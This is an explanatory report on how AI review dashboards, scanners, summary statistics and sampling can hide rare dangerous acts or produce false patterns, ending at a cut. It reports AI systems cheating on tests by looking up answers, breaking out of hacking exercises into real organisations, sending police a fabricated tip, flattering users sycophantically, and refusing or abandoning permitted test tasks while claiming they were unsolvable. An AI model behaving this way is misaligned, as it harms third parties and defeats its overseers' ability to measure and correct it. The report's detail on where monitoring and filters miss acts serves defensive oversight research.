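# Can dashboards for reviewing AI model behaviour hide real anomalies or create false ones?

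## What stands between a model's behaviour and the person reviewing it?

A dashboard for reviewing an AI model is any screen that presents the model's behaviour through scores, charts, filters or labels instead of full transcripts. A transcript is the complete record of one run of a model: its instructions, its outputs, the tools it called and the results those tools returned. Because transcripts are long and numerous, AI developers and government institutes use dashboards when they test models, and companies that build products on a model use them to monitor it in use. Several layers of software and human choice therefore come between the behaviour and the reviewer. A rare dangerous act can be lost in any of these layers, and some of them can also produce a pattern that isn't in the behaviour itself.

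### What the records contain

In an evaluation, testers give a model a task under conditions they control and usually score the outcome. A deployment log records people using the model for their own purposes, so it has no set task and often no score. Either record may come from a chatbot, which mostly converses, or an agent, which calls tools such as a web browser or a command line in a loop and decides its own next step.

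According to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a log can hold the messages and instructions that went into the model, its replies, any reasoning it wrote out along the way, its tool calls and the responses to them. It can also hold metadata, such as timestamps, error codes and counts of tokens (the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that language models process).

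An agent's transcript mostly alternates between the model's commands and the computer's output. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an excerpt in which OpenAI's GPT-5 works on a hacking exercise where the goal is to find a secret string. The model downloads walkthroughs of the exercise from the web, searches them for the letters that such strings start with, gets a match and submits it on its next turn. The task is scored as solved, and only the transcript shows that the model looked the answer up.

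### Why nobody reads them all

A single agent transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, as the AI research lab Transluce noted when it released Docent, its tool for searching transcripts. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a run of almost 13 million tokens, in which an agent had to write a machine-learning research paper. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours, or sixteen working weeks, to read it. The main agent delegated work to sub-agents 79 times, and those sub-agents generated 89% of the text, so a reviewer who followed only the main agent would see about a ninth of it.

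The number of runs is another obstacle. In July 2026 Anthropic looked for cases in which its Claude models had reached the open internet from hacking exercises that were supposed to have no connection to it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 141,006 runs. In six of them a model had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic later ran a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts. No staff could read that many, and Pilditch and colleagues point out that reviewers' time cannot keep up with the volume of transcripts and the pace of model releases.

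### From log to screen

Recording is the first step, and whatever it leaves out is missing from every later one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use switched off both the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons and the logging of suspicious traffic. The gap lasted eleven months and covered about 133 million exchanges on the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. A chart of logged alerts from those platforms would have been blank throughout, and a reader could not have told whether suspicious traffic was absent or just unrecorded. The raw transcripts survived, so Anthropic could later run a model over them. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, nearly all of them from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read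 the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

A person or program then selects the runs to examine. Analysts commonly discard incomplete runs, as Dubois and colleagues do in their worked example. This makes sense when studying scores, but less obviously when looking for dangerous acts, since the model's actions may have cut the run short. Selection also failed in Anthropic's July review, when an AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

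The next step is scoring or labelling, in which an automatic grader marks a run as a pass or a fail and scanners search it for particular behaviours. A scanner is an automated check, either a keyword search or a language model given a question to answer. A flag marks a transcript or action that may contain the behaviour. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system that gives each transcript to three language models, with a list of known ways to cheat and information about the intended solution. Each model returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reported the detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

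A scanner may receive less than the full transcript. The default in Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* removes system messages, the standing instructions at the top of a run. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, the statement that Claude had no internet access was in the system message, so a scanner on the default setting would judge the run without it.

Aggregation replaces many observations with one number, label or mark. Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can turn its logs into tables at four levels. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes tables with one row per evaluation, per sample (in effect, an attempt at a task), per message or per event. Each step up from events towards evaluations combines many rows into one. Users can also convert scanner results into scores, which the software summarises like any others.

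The choice of chart affects what a reviewer can see. CAISI presented its results on cheating as heatmaps, grids with a row for each model and a column for each task. The heatmap for Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, showed four cases in which a model solved a task by finding the answer online. Three were from GPT-5 and one was from OpenAI's earlier model o3. A bar chart with one bar per benchmark would have combined the four cases into a single bar of 0.3%.

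Last, a person reads the screen and decides which transcripts, if any, to open.

Small losses at each step add up. If each of the six steps preserves 90% of the dangerous acts that reach it, a reviewer will finally notice only 53% of them (0.9⁶). Nobody has measured the real figures for a whole chain, but the example shows why a good scanner or a good chart doesn't show that the other steps work.

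### The main kinds of review tool

Log viewers stay closest to the record. Inspect's viewer opens on a summary of results. From there, according to UK AISI's *Log Viewer*, a user can open individual samples and see their message histories and the grader's decisions.

Inspect Scout adds scanners, which are keyword searches or questions for a language model that users write and run over thousands of transcripts. UK AISI built the tool with the software group Meridian Labs, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. Users get a table of results that they can compare with labels people have assigned by hand, as Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* describes. METR uses the tool on completed evaluations, and its *Running Scout Scans* includes example scanners for reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting the grader), sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) and broken test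 environments.

Docent is for reviewers who do not yet know what they are looking for. It summarises, clusters and searches transcripts. Its agent also answers questions about a whole collection of runs in a report that Transluce says cites the runs behind each claim. In an early demonstration, Docent found that a set of hacking tasks lacked software packages the model was trying to use. Adding the packages raised the solve rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 68.6% to 78%. The original score had partly measured a faulty test set-up, which reviewers could not have detected from the score alone.

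Commercial trace monitors such as LangSmith, Langfuse, Arize Phoenix, Weights & Biases Weave and AgentOps serve companies that run AI applications. Pilditch and colleagues describe them as platforms for debugging, monitoring and inspecting traces, which are step-by-step records of what an application did. Their own tool, Transect, lines up labels and recorded events from a long run on one timeline, with links to the transcript.

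### Misses and false patterns

A miss is a real dangerous act that the reviewer does not notice. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On one of those pages, it sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report it. The company may have spent some of that time investigating after it discovered the act, so the act went unnoticed for at most two months. The tip was one form submission in a run made up of actions on web pages, so a summary screen would have had little to distinguish it from the rest.

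A false pattern is an apparent trend, cluster or outlier that comes from chance or from how the data was processed. The Transect run may contain one. A scanner labelled only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming hypotheses, but Pilditch and colleagues caution that it could give each output only one main label and may have missed hypotheses that came up during other work. The low count may therefore reflect the labelling method rather than how the agent does research.

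How hard it is to avoid either error depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all transcripts that contain the behaviour. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, report that models in its logs solved tasks by cheating 0.3% of the time on Cybench, 0.1% to 0.2% of the time for each kind of cheating on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and 4.8% of the time on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where models attack software with known weaknesses. These figures are all lower bounds, because the search may have missed cases.

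In an invented example, four models attempt each of 25 tasks 200 times, producing 20,000 transcripts. Six transcripts contain an unauthorised action, all from one model on one task. The rate is 0.03% across all transcripts, 0.12% across that model's 5,000 runs and 3% across its 200 runs of that task. The same six actions look negligible or alarming depending on which set of runs the rate covers. This clustering is realistic, since four of the six runs in Anthropic's July report were attempts by one model, Claude Opus 4.7, at one exercise. The base rate there was even lower, at about 0.004%.

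### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Signal detection theory, developed for radar and later used to study perception, supplies the standard terms for these errors. The hit rate is the share of real acts that raise an alarm, and the miss rate is the share that don't. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm. The theory applies both to a scanner that judges transcripts and to a person who checks a chart for anything odd. A reviewer who mistakes a false pattern in the chart for a real one has raised a false alarm.

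Suppose that a scanner gives every transcript a suspicion score, and that harmless and dangerous transcripts each form a bell curve of the same width. The dangerous ones score higher on average, but the curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The threshold is the score above which the scanner raises a flag. Applied to the invented set, with six dangerous transcripts and 19,994 harmless ones, the model gives these averages:

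| Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold, in standard deviations above the harmless average | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Dangerous transcripts flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 50% | 2.3% | 3 of 6 | 455 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 84% | 15.9% | 5 of 6 | 3,172 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 69% | 0.6% | 4 of 6 | 124 |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 catches two more dangerous runs and adds about 2,700 false alarms. With the same evidence, any threshold that catches more dangerous runs also flags more harmless ones. The last row shows a scanner with better evidence, which moves the curves for dangerous and harmless runs further apart and reduces both kinds of error. Still, only about 3% of its flags are real, because its 0.6% false-alarm rate applies to nearly 20,000 harmless transcripts and only six transcripts are dangerous.

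Scores from real scanners don't always follow a bell curve. Dubois and colleagues note in their guide that language models sometimes bunch their scores at particular values, so a small change in the threshold can move many transcripts across it at once. They also suggest ways to improve the evidence, such as telling the scanner what the intended solution was or making it cite the passage its verdict is based on.

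Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts combined a loose threshold with better evidence. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again, which covered seven runs, and no others of similar or worse severity. That is encouraging, but seven runs the company already knew about are a weak test of how often the search catches such incidents, and the figures would not include any act that both passes missed.

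## How do averages and summary scores make rare dangerous acts disappear?

In the invented set of 20,000 transcripts, one model takes an unauthorised action in six of its 5,000 runs. Suppose a grader scores every run from 1 (harmless) to 10 (dangerous), and gives those six runs a 10 and all the others a 1. The model's mean score is (4,994 × 1 + 6 × 10) / 5,000, or 1.011. The other three models score 1.000. A dashboard that rounds to one decimal place shows 1.0 for all four models.

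The rise equals the share of bad runs multiplied by the extra points each one scores: 0.0012 × 9 = 0.011. On this scale, an act that occurs in 0.12% of runs can't raise the mean by more than that, however serious it is. The scores of harmless runs also vary. If their standard deviation is 0.5, the means of two equally safe models with 5,000 runs each will typically differ by about 0.01 by chance, which is about as much as the six bad runs add. Smoothing a line over time, or reducing several judgements of a transcript to a majority label, can dilute rare events in a similar way.

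Developers publish scores on scales like this one. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a web summary of Anthropic's safety report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model about 1.4 out of 10 for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. If that is a mean over transcripts, it could come from mild lapses in many of them, or from the best possible score in 95.6% of them and the worst in the other 4.4%.

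Part of the problem is that the scale treats the worst act as only ten times as bad as a harmless run. If the six runs scored 10,000 each, the mean would be 13, which would be hard to overlook. An average can reflect rare disasters, but only if their scores realistically reflect how bad they are.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) averages an agent's consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score, but leaves safety out because an agent might behave safely 99% of the time and cause catastrophic harm the other 1%. Its separate safety score multiplies the probability of a violation by the average severity and subtracts the result from 1, counting a high-severity violation as 1 and a low-severity one as 0.25. Low frequency can still offset high severity in this score, so an agent that commits a high-severity violation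 in 1% of its runs scores 0.99, the same as an agent with low-severity violations in 4%. The paper also reports the frequency and severity of violations separately, so readers can tell the two agents apart.

### Other summaries of the same runs

A dashboard designer could choose a different statistic. These are the results for the affected model, first over all its runs and then over its 200 runs of the one task where the acts occurred:

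| Summary | All 5,000 runs | 200 runs of the affected task | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.011 | 1.27 | Rare acts barely change it |
| Median | 1 | 1 | Ignores anything that happens in under half of runs |
| 99th percentile | 1 | 10 | Jumps when bad runs pass 1% of the total |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 | One grading error can set it |
| Count | 6 of 5,000 | 6 of 200 | Imprecise when small, and silent on severity |

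A percentile reveals rare bad runs only if there are enough of them. The 99.9th percentile of the 5,000 runs is 10 with six bad runs, but it would be 1 with five. A designer who doesn't know the base rate of bad runs in advance has no good way to choose which percentile to show.

The maximum score catches all such acts that the grader recognises, but also the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly gives a 10 to one harmless run in 1,000, a perfectly safe model has an 18% chance of a maximum of 10 after 200 runs and a 99% chance after 5,000, so a model tends to look worse the more it is tested. The maximum is therefore useful for deciding which transcript to read first, but it is a poor way to compare models.

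Reporting a count with its denominator, such as six dangerous acts in 5,000 runs, keeps rare acts visible and shows how much testing was done. The estimated rate is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04% to 0.26%. That interval assumes the runs are independent, which is doubtful when all six acts come from one task.

The UK AI Security Institute counted the incidents when its own agents misbehaved in July 2026. Its technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. Those numbers rule out a one-off fault but don't show how serious each instance was. Readers need descriptions to judge that, such as the institute's account of an agent that proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project.

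### Pooling over tasks and models

Pooling the affected task with the 24 others lowers the model's mean from 1.27 to 1.011. Published figures often combine results in this way. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public dashboard of safety tests, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated as a mean of 25 scenarios. In November 2026 the figure for Google's Gemini 4 Neon was 8.0%. A model would get that figure if it cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario, or if it always cheated in two scenarios and never in the other 23. A company deciding where to use the model would want to know which pattern it follows.

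Summary scores can also hide differences in ability. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compares pairs of language models whose overall accuracy differs by less than five percentage points, and finds that some pairs have clearly different strengths across subjects and skills.

Pooling can also reverse a comparison, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose that companies trust model A more than model B and so give A most of the risky work, such as changing live servers. These invented counts show the runs with an unauthorised action:

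| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 2 of 1,000 (0.2%) | 16 of 4,000 (0.4%) |
| Risky tasks | 80 of 4,000 (2%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| All tasks | 82 of 5,000 (1.6%) | 56 of 5,000 (1.1%) |

Model B is twice as likely to misbehave on either kind of task, yet its overall rate is about a third lower because it mostly does routine work. This reversal can happen only when the models do different mixes of tasks. In the invented set of 20,000 transcripts, each model attempts every task 200 times, so a model that is worse on every task will also be worse overall. Deployment logs aren't balanced this way, because users decide which model to use for each task.

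*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) gives a milder example from real models. It examines whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The pooled results showed no such side effect, but separating out the ambiguous contexts showed that bias there had become significantly worse for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

Splitting the data can also conceal a model's behaviour if the split is based on something the model chose. Suppose model B causes problems because it opens a command line when it doesn't need one. A chart that compares the models separately for runs with and without a command line would remove much of the difference that matters. It is usually safe to split by something fixed before the run starts, such as the task.

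### What pass rates left out

Averages can hide common behaviour as well as rare acts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a study of 6,390 transcripts, in which nine models each attempted 71 hacking exercises ten times. The main result was the share of exercises each model solved at least once. The newest model from each of the two developers solved 55%, two to four times the figure for models from early 2024.

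Staff read a sample of failed attempts, then measured the length and make-up of all the transcripts and searched them for particular phrases. About 30% of the transcripts from a model they call B4 were roughly 800 messages long. In those, 95% of the model's messages were refusals, mostly entered into the tool for submitting answers. B4 called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. So for almost a third of its attempts, the results contained no evidence about whether B4 could do the task. Another model, B5, triggered its developer's usage-policy warning in 31% of transcripts. Three other models tended to give up, writing long messages that declared the task impossible or asked the user for help.

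The pass rate couldn't distinguish these failures from a lack of skill. It could also hide them completely, because a model needed only one success in ten attempts to pass an exercise. If a model solves an exercise in half of its serious attempts, refusing 30% of the time at random lowers its chance of at least one success from 99.9% to 98.7%. If it refuses every time, it scores zero on that exercise. The institute thinks B4 might have achieved a much higher pass rate if it had cooperated. Such an underestimate is a safety problem, because someone who gets round the refusals would have a more capable hacking assistant than the score indicated.

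The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* adds that agents with similar pass rates may differ in how often they take disruptive actions, misreport their progress or leave out important information. This is plausible, but the study did not measure it. The institute's staff were checking whether the scores reflected ability, and the problems they found affected 10% to 30% of a model's attempts. A single dangerous act in 6,390 transcripts would probably not have shown up in charts of message length either.

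The institute's scanner might have found one if anyone had written the right question for it. It used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to check messages one at a time, which was more reliable than giving it whole transcripts. Checking 90 failed attempts for one statement cost about £30. At that rate, checking the full set would cost around £2,100 per statement, though probably less because successful attempts were shorter.

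### Good numbers against a bad feeling

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The offline evaluations, which are fixed test sets covering areas such as maths, coding, chat performance and personality, "generally looked good", including those that tested behaviour. OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and their usage patterns.

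OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch. Some of them said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of those remarks alone, and it launched because of the positive signals from users. It completed the release on April 25. By April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it began a full rollback the next day. It later called the launch "the wrong call".

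Willison (2025) concluded that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and user tests over the testers. That seems right, but a more basic problem was that OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, so replacing a mean with a percentile or a maximum would have changed nothing. The user test was also a poor check. It relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to the training rewards, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on it.

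This was a widespread change in behaviour, so it is stronger evidence that problems can go unmeasured than that averages can hide rare acts. One failed launch also doesn't show how far to trust testers' impressions, because OpenAI does not report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems based on qualitative evidence, even when user tests look good.

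### Forecasting from the extremes

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If each had only one conversation a week, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations would happen about 500 times a week, but a test of a few thousand prompts would almost certainly miss it.

Near misses may still give some warning. When Anthropic investigated how its models had broken into real organisations during hacking exercises, it found two recurring faults. Claude tended to explain away evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic had already described milder forms of both in its safety reports.

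Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turned this idea into a forecasting method. For each test prompt they estimate an elicitation probability, p, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If 3 of 500 answers to a prompt explain how to make chlorine gas, p is 0.6%, although a tester who sampled one answer would probably have recorded a safe response. They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and keep only the ten highest scores. Writing S(ψ) for the share of prompts that score above ψ, they fit a straight line through those ten points:

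log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The score that one prompt in n will exceed is then −(log n + b)/a, which they convert back to a probability.

The line implies that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance. That step halves −log p, from 13.8 to 6.9. Halving it again gives a forecast of 3% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, and halving it once more gives 18% for the riskiest in 100,000. The average over the original 1,000 prompts would be close to zero and would not show this rising risk.

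Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that sought instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the other 28% missed by enough to raise the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A forecast based on the mean and standard deviation of all the scores was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. It was also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on extremes, so the extreme scores contained information that the average lacked.

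The method depends on two assumptions that Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) set out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The line must stay straight well beyond the test data, and the test set must include the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. They forecast the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, using real user prompts that a public dataset marked as toxic. Their worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. The invented set shows how the second assumption can fail. All six unauthorised actions come from one of the 25 tasks, and if the testers had left that task out, no line through the remaining scores would have pointed to it.

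The method also needs more data than an ordinary log contains, because a finished transcript records one answer to a prompt, and estimating the prompt's elicitation probability may take hundreds more. When any answer with useful instructions counted, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts.

Other methods make the rare behaviour more common, then correct for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, samples answers from it, and reweights them to estimate how often the original would give them. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) repeatedly keep the prompts with the most extreme responses and generate variations on them. They multiply the shares kept at each stage to estimate the behaviour's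 probability. If each stage keeps a tenth, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, but the behaviours they studied were overlong and repetitive answers, and their probabilities apply to artificial prompts, not to real use. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous, even in a test.

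### Where averages work well

Few measures track common behaviour better than an average. If a model misreports its progress in 5% of 5,000 runs, the margin of error is only about 0.6 percentage points, so a rise to 7% in the next version would stand out. One run wrongly scored 10 adds less than 0.002 to the mean of those runs, but it can raise the maximum from 1 to 10. Averages can also be compared between models if the mix of tasks is the same.

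Averages can even predict behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ordinary ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next response and measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. They also compared this method with tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. For the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered and whose real rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, against 54% for the difficult prompts. A reviewer who judged models only by their worst transcripts would have predicted most users' experience less well.

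The largest prediction error for the newest model, GPT-5.4, was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later measured 35.2, a 21-fold error that they attribute mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. They also acknowledge that their method is weak on very rare failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million, so the dashboard would usually show a rate of zero for a model that had the fault.

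## What do sampling and filtering keep from the reviewer?

In the invented set of 20,000 transcripts, six contain an unauthorised action. A reviewer who reads 200 transcripts at random has only about a 6% chance of seeing any of them. Each of the six has a 1% chance of being sampled, so the chance of missing all six is 0.99⁶, or 94%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would have to read about 7,860 transcripts, or 39% of the set. At ten minutes each, that is 33 weeks of full-time work.

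Spreading the sample evenly doesn't help. The set has 100 model-task pairs, and all six actions are in one pair, so reading two transcripts from each pair again gives a 6% chance. A reviewer who suspected the right model and task would need to read only 78 of that pair's 200 runs for the same 95% chance.

Dubois and colleagues suggest looking in likely places, such as runs that hit a token limit, runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. They also suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts to cover more of them. This is a reasonable way to learn how runs usually go, but the reviewer misses whatever the model did in the middle.

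Targeted samples can produce false patterns if someone charts them as random samples. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading extra transcripts from small but important categories, such as mental health crises that make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations. If a reviewer raises that category's share to half of the sample, a fault that occurs only in those conversations will look ten times as common as it is, unless the analyst weights the results by each category's real share.

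### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose that a reviewer reads n random transcripts and finds nothing wrong. If the true share of bad transcripts is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

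After 200 clean transcripts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5%. In a set of 20,000, that would be 300 unauthorised actions, fifty times the real number. The reviewer would have to read 10,000 clean transcripts to bring the bound down to the true rate of 0.03%. This is more than the 7,860 above because the rule assumes an endless supply of transcripts, whereas a reviewer reading a fixed set gradually uses it up. The 7,860 figure is therefore the right one for a claim about these 20,000 runs, while the rule of three suits a claim about how the model will behave in future.

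The approximation fails for very small samples. For two clean transcripts it gives an upper bound of 150%, while the exact formula gives 78%. A dashboard might have one cell for each of the 100 model-task pairs, coloured green if a reviewer read two transcripts and found no problem. Even if all 100 cells were green, none of them would rule out that the model misbehaves in three quarters of its runs at that task.

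The rule also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad act in the transcripts they read. If they notice only half, the bound after 200 transcripts doubles to 3%. The sample also has to come from the runs the claim is about, because 200 transcripts from five tasks give little evidence about the other twenty.

### Five real flags among two hundred

A scanner can examine every transcript, so it avoids the limits of a small sample, but it makes errors of its own. Suppose it flags 80% of the transcripts with an unauthorised action and 1% of the harmless ones. On average it will flag 4.8 of the six bad transcripts and 200 of the 19,994 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its flags are real. In general:

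share of flags that are real = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, s is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When b is tiny, f has the most effect on the share of flags that are real. Raising the hit rate from 80% to 100% would increase that share only from 2.3% to 2.9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would increase it to 19%. For half of the flags to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one in 4,200 harmless transcripts.

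Reading the flagged transcripts finds far more real cases than reading at random, even though only 2% of the flags are correct. The 205 flagged transcripts contain 4.8 real cases on average, while 205 random ones would contain 0.06. If the scanner also cites the passage that triggered each flag, a person can check the list much faster than by reading every transcript in full.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's scans of its training environments, the automated tasks on which its models practise, for faults such as rewards that a model can earn by cheating. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to judge each flag the scans raised, and faulty environments were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them. Reviewers also dismissed some correct flags as false alarms.

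If nobody reads the flagged transcripts, a chart of flags can mislead. Dubois and colleagues warn that language models used as graders can give higher ratings to longer outputs and to outputs from models similar to themselves. Suppose a scanner checks 5,000 runs from each of two models, and wrongly flags 2% of the wordy model's runs and 0.5% of the terse model's. The chart would show 100 flags against 25, so the wordy model would look four times as dangerous even if neither had misbehaved.

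In principle, an analyst can correct for false alarms without reading any transcripts, by estimating the true rate as (share flagged − f) / (s − f), where s is the share of real incidents the scanner flags and f is the false-alarm rate. In the invented set, the scanner flags 1.024% of transcripts, and the formula correctly gives 0.03%. But if the analyst believes the false-alarm rate is 1.1% instead of the actual 1%, the formula gives −0.1%, which is impossible. The method works well for common behaviour, but for an act this rare the analyst would need to know the false-alarm rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point.

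The 80% hit rate can also mislead. The same model took all six bad actions on the same task, so the transcripts probably look alike, and a scanner that misses one may well miss the rest. In the extreme case, where the scanner catches either all six or none, there is a 20% chance that it flags none. If its errors were independent, that chance would be 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000.

### What common filters remove

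Dubois and colleagues discarded incomplete runs, leaving 1,247 transcripts from four models on 15 hacking challenges. They were studying why models refuse tasks, and broken or empty runs contain little evidence about that. In a search for dangerous acts, the same filter could discard runs that ended because the agent deleted a file the test software needed or attacked the server it was running on.

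Monitoring can end runs too. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic introduced a classifier that monitors evaluations for attempts to escape the test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If the log records those runs as incomplete, an analyst who later keeps only completed runs will discard the ones in which a model tried to escape. The alerts would still exist, but a chart of the remaining runs would show no escape attempts.

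Keyword searches can miss behaviour that is worded in unexpected ways. When a model scored unexpectedly badly on hacking challenges, Dubois and colleagues read some of the low-scoring runs and found that the agent was declining steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. To see how common this was, they searched the model's messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but a manual check showed that it wasn't good enough, because models refused in many different ways, especially across model generations, and some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword. A chart of keyword matches could therefore have shown refusals falling from one generation to the next when only the phrasing had changed.

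Keyword searches work better on text written by ordinary software than on text written by a model. The error for a missing program is typically "command not found", whichever model typed the command. Searching the tool calls and their results is therefore usually a safer way to find dangerous acts than searching the model's description of what it is doing.

Dubois and colleagues then replaced the keywords with a language model that sorted transcripts into four categories, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal. In a test on 400 samples, it scored 0.998 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of refusals caught with the share of flags that are correct. When they reviewed the results, they found that some models had abandoned the task while claiming that it was unsolvable or that the environment was broken. Although the classifier had scored almost perfectly, its definition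 of an indirect refusal did not cover these cases, so they widened it.

That test was possible because refusals were common. A random sample of 400 transcripts from the invented set would contain 0.12 unauthorised actions on average. Most such samples would contain none, so reviewers couldn't use them to measure the scanner's hit rate.

Model-based scanners also tend to do badly on long inputs, so analysts often give them only part of a transcript. The guide's suggestions include scanning just the tool calls or just the last ten messages. In an 800-message run, the last ten messages are about 1% of the record. Another is to stop at the first detection, which works for a yes-or-no question such as whether the model ever refused. But a scanner that stops at a minor lapse will miss any serious one later in the run.

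Score thresholds remove more cases. CAISI required an average confidence of at least 5 out of 10 from its three reviewer models. If one model gives a case 9 and the other two give it 2, the average is 4.3 and the case is removed. Such a rule is useful because scanners sometimes report content that is clearly not in the transcript. But a lone high score is sometimes correct, and Dubois and colleagues recommend reading cases where scanners disagree or where the score is close to the threshold.

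Privacy rules can also hide rare events. Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, lets staff study how people use Claude without reading their conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a language model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, because a description of a very small group might identify someone. Even an alarming conversation therefore can't appear as a group of its own. If the minimum were 20 accounts, Clio would either discard the six unauthorised actions with their small group or put them in a larger group whose title describes ordinary work.

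That makes Clio a poor tool for finding isolated acts, but it can find things that a reader of individual transcripts would miss. Anthropic reported that Clio exposed a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the company's rules.

### Reading what the scanner passed over

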